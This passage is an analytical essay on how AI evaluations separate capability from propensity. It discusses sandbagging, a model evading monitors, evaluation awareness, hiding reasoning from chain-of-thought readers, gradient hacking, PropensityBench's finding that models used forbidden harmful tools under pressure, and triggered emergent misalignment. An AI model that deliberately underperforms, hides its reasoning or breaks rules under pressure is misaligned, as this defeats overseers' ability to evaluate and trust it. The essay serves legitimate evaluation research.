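The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) pointed out that regulators and developers constantly discuss what models can do, but hardly anyone had asked what this means. They thought most researchers were using a simple definition, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of *background conditions*. These conditions include everything besides the model's learned weights that affects its output, such as the prompt and how each next word is chosen. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use the same idea to describe evaluations, and add to these conditions the tools the model can use, any limit on tokens or queries, and the computing hardware.

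This definition rightly allows a model to have a capability that it doesn't show in poor conditions, but Harding and Sharadin argued that it also counts lucky or irrelevant successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without adding. Similarly, researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of the questions in a standard test about cause and effect, so a high score would be poor evidence that it can reason about causes.

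Harding and Sharadin therefore added a condition from an old tradition in philosophy, which analyses "she can swim" as roughly "she would swim if she tried". On their account, a model $M$ can do a task $\varphi$ if there are background conditions $B$ in which, across many examples of the task, it would succeed if it tried:

$$M \text{ can do } \varphi \iff \text{for some } B:\ \text{tries}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{succeeds}(\varphi), \text{ reliably in } B.$$

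The arrow has to mean more than the "if" of elementary logic. That "if" makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false, so a model that never tried a task would count as able to do it.

Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. Trying in this sense requires no will or desires. They proposed a behavioural test in which the output should change when the tester changes something in the input that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding will give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that always answers 57 fails the first check. A model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to pick 57.

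A tester who follows this account discards every output that wasn't an attempt and scores the rest. If few attempts are left, the score is weak evidence.

One can also define capability without mentioning trying. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's average score $m$, over a range of questions $q$ and prompts $p$, is well above some baseline $\tau$ and survives small changes of wording:

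$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m(M; q, p)\right] \ge \tau.$$

This average is easier to measure. But if a model knows how to make a nerve agent and refuses under nearly every prompt, its average is close to zero, so it lacks the capability by this definition. The paper handles such cases by distinguishing *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which require further training. Safety testers care a great deal about latent capabilities, since a user may find a prompt that the testers missed. They therefore still have to ask what the model could do if it tried.

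### What this does to separability

I think the conditional analysis keeps capability and propensity fairly separate as concepts, even though its definition of capability seems to include propensity.

Capability concerns what would happen if the model tried, and propensity concerns how often it tries. Harding and Sharadin used this distinction to explain why training on human ratings makes models write less hate speech even though a little further fine-tuning brings it back. The training makes models try less often but mostly doesn't change what would happen if they tried. Harding and Sharadin suggested that testers measure and report a model's propensity to try as well as its capability.

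If training worked so well that no prompt could ever make a model attempt a task, most people would probably agree that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin thought that philosophers' existing amendments to the conditional analysis could handle this case. No current training method is reliable enough to make it a pressing problem.

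Measurement is where separability runs into trouble. If a model succeeds at a task, and not by accident or from memory, it has the capability, whatever its motives. If it fails, there are two explanations:

$$\text{fails}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{did not try}(\varphi) \,\lor\, \text{cannot do}(\varphi).$$

Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but failure shows that it can't only if the tester can rule out that it didn't try. This is unfortunate for safety work, because a developer who argues that a model is incapable of something dangerous relies on its failures as evidence.

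The behavioural test for trying can't always distinguish inability from deliberate failure. A model that adds two numbers correctly and then subtracts one would pass both checks, because its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. It would look like a model that tries to add and can't. A tester would soon notice such a regular error and find a better explanation, but if the task is to find a flaw in a large program, a deliberate miss could look exactly like an honest one. Harding and Sharadin accepted that behaviour will sometimes not settle whether a model is trying, and that finding out may require looking inside it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young wrote in 2026 that researchers did not yet understand models' internals well enough to assess safety rigorously that way.

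### Why a capable model may score badly

The most ordinary reason for a misleadingly low score is *weak elicitation*, in which the model tries but the tester gives it a poor prompt, too few tokens or the wrong tools. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that the best method for a model may not be the best one for a person. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Making the agents work as people do might have lowered their scores. Models may also imitate human answers when they could do better.

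A *trained refusal* is different because the model doesn't attempt the task at all. This is usually obvious from the output, and a developer can get around it by testing a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported testing whether the model could run a harmful online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. Some reluctance may survive in a helpful-only model, but Redwood Research thought developers could probably remove it by including some dangerous tasks in the training, since a general aversion to harm would also show up on those tasks.

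*Sandbagging* is harder to deal with because the model fails on purpose, which looks like inability. Researchers have observed models deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could avoid detection when told to, even by monitors designed to catch it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that such findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. They are therefore evidence that Astra can sandbag, but little evidence that it tends to.

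Testers can usually reduce the error from weak elicitation or refusal by doing more work, and neither problem depends much on whether the model is misaligned. Sandbagging makes the test least accurate for the models that a developer should worry about most. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether a model performed poorly on purpose if a monitor can see only the model's actions.

### How often models recognise a test

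A model that underperformed at everything would be a bad product, and its developer would try to train the problem away. To underperform selectively, a model needs some way to tell which tasks are tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a tool for measuring this ability, treats sandbagging as one of two ways evaluation awareness can distort a capability result. The other is cheating, in which a model uses its knowledge of the test to score higher than it should.

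Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes in its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it produces before answering) that it may be in a test. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes several of these figures. Some come from Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage. Others come from OpenAI's simulation, in which models continued more than 54,000 real internal coding tasks while another model imitated the tools.

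| Setting | Model | Share with written evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | A mixture of models | 0.76% |

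The gap between Apollo's tests and the simulated work suggests that realistic settings help a lot, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The simulation was fairly convincing. A judge model asked to pick the real version from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that perfect imitation would give. Astra still wrote about being tested more than three times as often as Sol did.

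Other developers' models show the same behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* relays Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8 expressed more evaluation awareness than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview. One automated measure pointed the other way, but Anthropic seemed confident that it was wrong. The behaviour also has more than one source, so developers cannot eliminate it by removing just one. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn attributed it mostly to alignment training in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to capability training in another model.

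These numbers do not measure sandbagging. A model that recognizes a test may try harder, as students usually do in an exam. Apollo's figures also come from propensity tests, so they may not carry over to capability tests. Models might recognize capability tests more often, since a capture-the-flag challenge doesn't look much like ordinary work. Recognition could also lower a score without any deception. On a test of breaking into software, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible, and a model that wrongly decided it was might give up early.

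A model can also be wrong when it writes that it is being tested. AISI noted that, in earlier security incidents, models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated. The more important problem here is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI measured how well models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. Astra could also do much more than earlier models without written reasoning. A chain of thought that doesn't mention testing is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model hasn't recognised a test.

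Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and used a model to search them for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic assumed that a sandbagging model would probably reveal its plan at least once. Mowshowitz doubted that this assumption would continue to hold, and thought it would fail when it mattered most.

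Reading transcripts for mentions of sandbagging can reveal it even if the model mentions it only rarely. Suppose that a model sandbags in 100 of the transcripts and has an independent 5 per cent chance of mentioning it in each. The chance that none of the 100 contains a mention is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. But if the model never writes about sandbagging, none of them will contain a mention, and reading more transcripts won't help.

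### How much a reassuring result is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much sandbagging could matter. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models have some dangerous capability and that a fifth of those are misaligned, so 2 per cent of all models are both capable and misaligned. A test clears every incapable model, and it also wrongly clears 10 per cent of capable ones. If misaligned models try as hard as the others, the chance that a cleared model is both capable and misaligned is

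$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.002}{0.91} \approx 0.2\%.$$

The test has cut the risk to about a tenth of what it was. Now suppose that capable, misaligned models recognise the test and sandbag well enough for it to clear 90 per cent of them. The other capable models still try, so the test clears only 10 per cent of those. The chance becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.9 + 0.08 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.018}{0.926} \approx 1.9\%.$$

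The developer has learned almost nothing about whether the model is both dangerously capable and misaligned, the combination it most wants to rule out. If the misaligned models passed the evaluation every time, the probability of that combination would be about 2.2 per cent, so a reassuring result would slightly raise the estimated risk.

The test still provides some evidence about capability. The chance that a model is capable falls from 10 per cent before the test to about 2.8 per cent once it is cleared, compared with 1.1 per cent if no model sandbags. But about 69 per cent of the capable models that are cleared are misaligned, up from 20 per cent of capable models before the test.

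This matters for the reasoning that puts a ceiling on risk by estimating the chance $P(C)$ that a model is capable. The ceiling is still valid. But if $m$ is the share of capable models that are misaligned and $s$ is the chance that such a model gets through, the chance that the test clears a capable model is

$$P(\text{cleared} \mid C) = 0.1\,(1-m) + s\,m.$$

To work out $P(C)$ after a reassuring test, a developer needs to estimate $m$ and $s$, so the developer still has to estimate propensity, which the ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary. Sandbagging matters less in practice if misalignment is rare, but assuming that it is rare is itself a claim about propensity. If only 1 per cent of capable models were misaligned, sandbagging would raise the chance that a cleared model is capable only from about 1.1 to 1.2 per cent.

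### Fine-tuning on the task

Testers can try to make $s$ smaller. In 2023 Evan Hubinger argued that ordinary tests, in which the tester just gives the model a prompt, would become untrustworthy once models could recognise them. He proposed fine-tuning the model on the task before testing it. For example, a tester could write a large set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split it at random, train the model on one half and test it on the other. Training penalises wrong answers whether or not they are deliberate, so deliberate failure should tend to disappear.

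To keep hiding a capability during this training, a model would have to interfere with the training itself, which Hubinger called *gradient hacking*. He thought this would be so difficult that testers could probably trust the results until models were well beyond human ability, except where a model could keep notes for itself or edit its own weights.

In the invented example, if fine-tuning meant that 30 rather than 90 per cent of capable, misaligned models were cleared, the chance that a cleared model is both capable and misaligned would fall from 1.9 to about 0.7 per cent. This would be a substantial gain, even though the method is imperfect.

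Redwood Research was less worried about gradient hacking than about "more boring failures", such as demonstrations that are too few or that miss the model's best method. Clymer and colleagues had also warned about this. A commenter on Hubinger's post gave a similar example from the arcade game Q*bert, where a learning program had found a bug that ordinary good play would not reveal. Fine-tuning on expert human play might never bring out the ability to exploit it. Random splitting also helps only when there is plenty of data. With five dangerous tasks for training and five for testing, a model could learn to do its best on the first five and still underperform on one of the others.

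If people can recognise success but can't demonstrate it, testers can use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for successful attempts. But testers can't reward a success that never happens, so they may miss a skill that the model doesn't show during training. Hubinger suggested starting with whatever examples people can provide and then using reinforcement learning to build on them.

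Fine-tuning is still the strongest answer to sandbagging for the models of 2026. OpenAI's findings about Astra concern monitors that watch for sandbagging, and do not show that a model could keep sandbagging through training on the task. But fine-tuning is harder to apply now that the most worrying tasks have become longer and harder to demonstrate. A tester can write thousands of questions about biology, but can't easily supply thousands of examples of an attack that takes an expert 20 hours. On some tasks, models already do better than the experts who would provide the examples. Outside testers also have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and cited the short testing period and the model's evaluation awareness as reasons not to conclude much from its low rates of misbehaviour.

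A model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have learned the skill from the training, so its success doesn't prove that the original model had it. A developer looking for an upper limit on capability can accept this, since overestimating capability is the more cautious error. Harding and Sharadin suggested that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

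### Models too weak to deceive

Another reply is that sandbagging requires skill, so a tester can treat a weak model's failures as real inability. Redwood Research thought the models available when it wrote were not capable enough to sandbag selectively. It listed three kinds of evidence a developer could use: the model can't work out how to sandbag when asked, its scores fit the trend from smaller models, and it does better on easy questions than on hard ones in the usual way.

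Using a capability test to justify trusting capability tests is somewhat circular, since a model that could sandbag might also hide that ability. But the circularity doesn't undermine the justification if testers start with models as limited as GPT-2 and follow the skill as it develops. The other two kinds of evidence don't depend on the model's answers about sandbagging.

This reply has failed for the strongest models of 2026. It is a claim about inability, so a model that sandbags under instruction refutes it, even if that model would never sandbag unprompted, and Astra has done this. Trend lines are not much help in detecting sandbagging either. AISI's revised doubling time for cyber horizons roughly doubled the growth it expected over a year, so a model on the faster trend that hid half of its true horizon would have looked normal on the slower one.

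Sandbagging can't produce a high score, so it gives no reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The results most open to doubt are those about what the strongest models still can't do, such as Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 could not run an influence campaign alone. Anthropic addressed refusals by testing the helpful-only version, but a developer relying on such a result also needs evidence that the model was trying, either from fine-tuning it on the task or from knowledge of its propensities.

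## 2025 to 2026: whether propensity can be measured apart from capability

A model that never copies itself to another server may be well behaved, or it may not know how. Similarly, a model that fails a capability test may not have tried. If a model tries a harmful act with probability $t$ and succeeds with probability $k$ when it tries, a tester who counts completed acts will see them at the rate $tk$, and a count of zero won't show which factor is zero.

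One way to separate propensity from capability is to make the act so easy that any model could do it. Then $k$ is close to 1, and the rate mostly reflects $t$.

### Giving models a dangerous tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models would do with capabilities they might not yet have. It gave models simulated tools for hacking, biological and chemical weapons work, and self-proliferation, and recorded whether the models used them.

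Each scenario gives the model a workplace job, a task, and two tools that could finish the task. The safe tool needs information that the model has to look up first, while the harmful tool needs no input. In one cybersecurity case, the harmful tool gets access to log files by forcibly raising the model's access rights. The model's instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do.

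Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool and not in the call. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool, which is the only one that finishes the task.

If the model hasn't used the harmful tool after a first round of up to 12 turns, it gets a message that puts it under pressure, and then another 12 turns. There are twelve such messages, each more intense than the last, and the senders rise from automated notices to executives and board members. A full run can last 156 turns. The pressure in any one run is of a single kind:

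- a deadline;
- a threat to the company's finances;
- a shortage of computing power or reliable data;
- an offer of more authority;
- a threat to replace the model or shut it down;
- a sign that nobody is likely to notice misconduct.

Sehwag and colleagues call the last kind "evaluation awareness", a confusing name because the category concerns weak oversight, not whether the model recognises a test.

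The benchmark combines each of 979 basic scenarios with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. Language models wrote the scenarios from hand-made outlines, and 54 human reviewers checked them. Two of the models tested, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among those used to write and check scenarios. That might have favoured some models over others, but the results for these two were at opposite ends of the range.

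A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it calls the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four domains $D$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d \in D} \frac{\text{tasks in } d \text{ with a harmful call}}{\text{all tasks in } d}.$$

Sehwag and colleagues reported it without pressure, with pressure, and with pressure after they had given the harmful tool a harmless name.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure, harmful name | Pressure, harmless name |
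|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
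| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

On average, models chose the harmful option in 18.6 per cent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it. In *Crumbling Under Pressure*, a summary for Scale AI, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) described this as models choosing the harmful option in nearly half of all high-stakes scenarios. That is true of the benchmark, but it isn't an estimate of how often models misbehave in workplace use, where the safe method usually works and models rarely receive messages from the chief executive.

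The effect of the tools' names is harder to explain away. o4-mini's rate of using the harmful tool rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent when a tool described as forcing higher access was renamed as one for enabling "direct log access", although its function and the warnings about it stayed the same. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that some models avoid alarming words and don't reason much about consequences. The Gemini models' rates rose only slightly, but that isn't evidence of deeper understanding, because they already used the harmful tool in most tasks and their rates had little room to rise.

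Changing the tools' names can also make the score depend on capability. To avoid a harmless-sounding tool, a model has to connect it with a warning it read many turns earlier, so a high score could reflect poor attention as well as willingness. When the researchers asked models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" over 99 per cent of the time. Ignorance of the rule is therefore unlikely to explain the results with harmful-sounding names, which the researchers compared with these answers. The answers don't show whether o4-mini kept track of the rule once the name had changed.

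### How much of the rise comes from pressure

A model under full pressure also has many more chances to misbehave. The figure without pressure covers one round, while the figure with pressure covers up to thirteen. If a model had the same independent chance $p$ of using the harmful tool in every round, its chance of doing so at least once would be

$$1-(1-p)^{13}.$$

For GPT-4o, with $p$ at 4.7 per cent, this comes to 46.5 per cent, almost exactly the 46.1 per cent that Sehwag and colleagues observed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the prediction is 39 per cent, half the observed 77.8 per cent. Something in the later rounds clearly changed that model's behaviour, but either the pressure or the repeated error messages could have been the cause. For Claude Sonnet 4, the prediction is 38 per cent, about three times the observed rate.

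Rounds in the same conversation aren't independent, so this is only a rough comparison, but the timing of the failures fits it. When GPT-4o used the harmful tool, it did so after nearly six pressure messages on average, about the middle of the run, as expected from a small, steady risk. Claude Sonnet 4 did so after fewer than two on average. It seems to have used the tool early or not at all, so a longer run might have raised GPT-4o's score a lot and Claude's very little.

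The timing of the harmful calls is better evidence that pressure had an effect. For some models, more than 90 per cent of these calls came immediately after a pressure message. Models also often cited the pressure when explaining their actions, although their most common justification was that they needed the harmful tool to finish the task. This fits Sehwag and Siegel's view that the harm in these scenarios comes mostly from a drive to finish the task rather than from malice.

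### Whether propensity is "orthogonal" to capability

Sehwag and colleagues called propensity a "distinct and orthogonal axis of evaluation". As evidence, they cited a correlation of about 0.10 between the models' scores under pressure and their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

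The sample was twelve models. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent cases is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

which here runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. The result is therefore compatible with no relationship, with more capable models being considerably safer, and with their being considerably more dangerous. Even the sign is unclear. The caption of the relevant graph describes a positive correlation between capability and propensity to harm, while the main text describes one between capability and safety, which would be the opposite.

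The twelve models also come from only five developers, so they aren't independent cases. All three Google models scored 68 per cent or more and all four OpenAI models scored below 47, so a developer's training methods probably matter a lot. Among OpenAI's models, the later ones did better than GPT-4o. If each developer's models became safer as they became more capable, but the developers started from very different levels of safety, the correlation across all twelve could be close to zero.

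LMArena is also an odd measure for this purpose, because voters reward pleasant and useful answers, which have little to do with skill at virology or at breaking into networks.

Despite these problems, the evidence supports the weaker claim that general capability doesn't fix a model's propensity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were both among the leading models of 2025, but one used the harmful tool more than seven times as often as the other. This difference is enough to make propensity worth measuring, though propensity and capability may still be related.

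All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, and results for newer ones are scarce. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model*, Meta tested its Muse Spark model under simulated operational pressure before releasing it in 2026. In October 2026, the overview page of Scale Labs, which ranks models for Scale AI, listed GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on several other benchmarks but did not show PropensityBench. The 2025 scores are weak evidence about newer models, because developers may since have trained against this kind of failure and the models may be better at spotting an artificial test.

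### A formula with too much and too little

A single percentage like the PropensityBench score depends heavily on which situations the testers chose. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried instead to estimate a model's position on a scale that would predict its behaviour on new tasks.

They started from an equation that psychologists use to score exams:

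$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the person or model, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. It always rises with $\theta$, because more ability never makes success less likely.

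More of a tendency often does hurt. Suppose a model can have \$10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of \$30, or a 1 per cent chance of \$500. On average these are worth \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the \$10 and a reckless one goes for the \$500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore gave each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiplied two curves together:

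$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

The first curve is low when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is low when the model has too much. If $r$ is half the width of the band between the limits, then $a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$ and $A = \sigma(a'r)^{-2}$. These adjustments make the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow the band, and keep it near one half at the edges.

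For the gamble, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues placed the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With $a = 1$, the formula gives a 100 per cent chance of success at −1, 90 per cent at 0, 54 per cent at 1 and 17 per cent at 2.

In the other example, a model chooses between a red pot and a blue pot, and the right choice is the one with more money. If red holds \$100 and blue holds \$101, even a slight liking for red leads to a mistake. If blue holds \$200, only a much stronger liking does. A liking for blue does no harm in either case, so there is no lower limit and the chance of success is $\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$.

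Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 2, the upper limit is 0 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second, and the model's propensity to pick red is 1. The model then picks correctly about 12 per cent of the time from the first pair and 95 per cent from the second, a difference due entirely to the task.

Removing the upper limit instead turns the formula back into the exam equation. In this framework, a capability is a trait that a model can't have too much of. The framework is elegant, but it puts capability and propensity on the same kind of scale without showing that they vary independently.

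It also suits some dangerous propensities better than others. Refusal has a sensible range, since a model that refuses too little helps poisoners and one that refuses too much is useless to chemists. Secretly copying itself to another server has no such range, because a model should never do it.

The experiments measured milder tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each tendency, the researchers wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that lack of ability would rarely cause a mistake. They tested twelve models with no special instructions and with seven prompts that pushed the models to different points on the scale. The estimates generally followed the prompts, usually with a correlation of at least 0.9. Exceptions included Nvidia's Nemotron model, whose correlation on introversion was only 0.12.

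This is good evidence that the method can detect a tendency that someone has deliberately introduced. It is also evidence that a sentence or two of instructions can greatly change many of these tendencies.

### What propensity adds to prediction

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues next tried to predict which of 360 questions each model would get right. Half the questions could not be answered from the supplied text, so the model should have declined them. Every question had ratings for 18 kinds of ability it demanded. The researchers compared predictions based on these ratings alone with predictions that also used ratings for the four propensities.

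AUROC measures a predictor's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For models with a neutral prompt, the average AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.693 when the predictor used all four propensities. Typical gains for individual models were 0.02 or 0.03.

On six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, the average gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not seen, and ten of twelve models improved. When the predictor had seen questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from chance.

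These gains are small, and propensity may not have produced them. The predictor used ratings of each question rather than a model's measured position on the scale, and additional descriptions of a question might improve predictions whatever they described. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a model acts as an agent. This seems plausible, but they left it for later work.

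### Answers to questionnaires

Many safety tests ask a model what it would do. They describe a situation in a few sentences, offer some possible actions and record which one the model picks. This takes much less work than building thousands of simulated workplaces, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued in March 2026 that the answers are a poor guide to what AI agents do.

In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire it tomorrow, that it has access to the company's files, and that it could secretly copy itself. It must then answer whether it will do so. An agent in that position would have to notice its planned retirement in a cheerful email about a product update, surrounded by unrelated text such as a fire safety policy and a conversation about lunch. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice or suggest copying itself as an option.

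An agent's output also differs from a questionnaire answer, which is one choice from a short list. The agent produces a course of action made up of many small steps, each of which may look innocent, and it adapts as it sees the result of each step. The software around it may give it a memory and prompt it to plan, so even its reasoning can differ from that of the same model answering a question.

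A questionnaire can still be useful if its answers predict behaviour, as personality tests for people do to some extent. As their most direct evidence against this for models, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cited findings that models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two incompatible answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one must be wrong. They also cited studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents.

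The second kind of evidence shows that agents behave worse than chatbots on average. But the models with the best questionnaire answers might still be the best-behaved agents, in which case questionnaires would at least rank models correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young described their evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

The PropensityBench results support their side. Models that almost unanimously said a tool was forbidden went on to use it in 10.5 to 79 per cent of tasks. This doesn't directly test a questionnaire about future behaviour, because knowing a rule isn't quite the same as predicting that one will keep it. But a tester with only the stated answers would have found almost no difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

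### Simulated tools and real powers

PropensityBench avoids several of these problems because its models act over many turns and aren't asked for a prediction. But it presents the harmful act as one clearly described option and spells out the consequences. When a model calls the tool, it only gets text back. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledged that real tools in an isolated environment would be more realistic, particularly for hacking.

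A model that suspects a simulation may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may use the harmful tool because it concludes that no one can get hurt, so it's hard to know which way the suspicion biases the results. The later pressure messages are absurd (some threaten near-certain bankruptcy), which could encourage either reaction.

A more basic objection would apply even to a perfect simulation. The benchmark is meant to measure what today's model would do if it had a dangerous capability, but a model that really had the capability would have been trained further, perhaps on millions of lines of attack code or on long tasks that rewarded it for finishing at any cost. That training could also have changed its propensities. The measurement would carry over only if developers could add the capability to today's model without changing its propensities.

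### How easily propensities change

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant put security flaws into its code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of AI. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did.

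In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the misalignment. One natural reading is that secretly sabotaging a user's program is evidence of a certain kind of character, and that the model learned something about that character as well as the code.

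These results are evidence both for and against a stable propensity. If training on one kind of bad behaviour brings out many others, models may have fairly general dispositions, and a test in one area would be informative about others. But 6,000 short examples were enough to change those dispositions, so a measurement might no longer hold after the next round of training. Most of the altered model's answers were still acceptable, which suggests that the training had not simply reversed its character.

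Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its broader misalignment appeared only with the trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found a well-behaved model.

Capability testers often fine-tune models to bring out hidden skills, but this may also change the models' propensities. The safest procedure is to measure capability on the fine-tuned copy and propensity on the model that people will use. Even then, someone who fine-tunes a released model to make it better at hacking may also change its propensities.

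Betley and colleagues' main evidence is answers to questions in a chat, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection applies to it. The same models could behave better or worse as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cited a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which ordinary training on human ratings made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent. A tester could not have reported a single level of misalignment for that model, because its behavior depended on the setting.

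### Differences between situations

A propensity is a tendency in a given range of situations, so the concept still holds if a model's behavior varies somewhat between them, just as people are braver in some circumstances than in others. Testers face a problem when the ranking of models changes between situations, because they then can't even say which model is safer without specifying the situation.

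In PropensityBench, comparisons between models depended on the test conditions. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool at nearly the same rate, 3.6 and 3.7 per cent. Under pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used it more than six times as often. When the tools had harmful names, o4-mini looked about twice as safe as o3-mini, but when the names were harmless it looked worse. Results also varied by subject. Under pressure and with harmful names, o4-mini used the harmful tool in 4.3 per cent of biology tasks and 31.3 per cent of cybersecurity tasks.

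Behaviour can also vary when the situation stays the same, and a stable average score does not rule this out. PropensityBench scores had standard deviations of about one percentage point or less between runs. A model that tossed a fair coin to decide what to do in each of 5,874 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, although no one could predict what it would do in any particular task.

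Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Propensities may also become less stable in long, difficult tasks. If so, a test made easy to remove the influence of capability will make the model look more predictable than it is in difficult work. This is a guess, since a model could be erratic at mathematics but consistently refuse to build weapons.

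### What greater capability does to a fixed disposition

Suppose, in spite of all this, that a model's disposition stayed exactly the same while it became more capable. It could still do far more harm. PropensityBench shows every model the harmful shortcut, but in ordinary work a model has to find the shortcut first. If $f$ is the chance that it does, the rate of completed harmful acts is

$$f \times t \times k,$$

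where $t$ is again the chance that the model tries and $k$ the chance that it succeeds.

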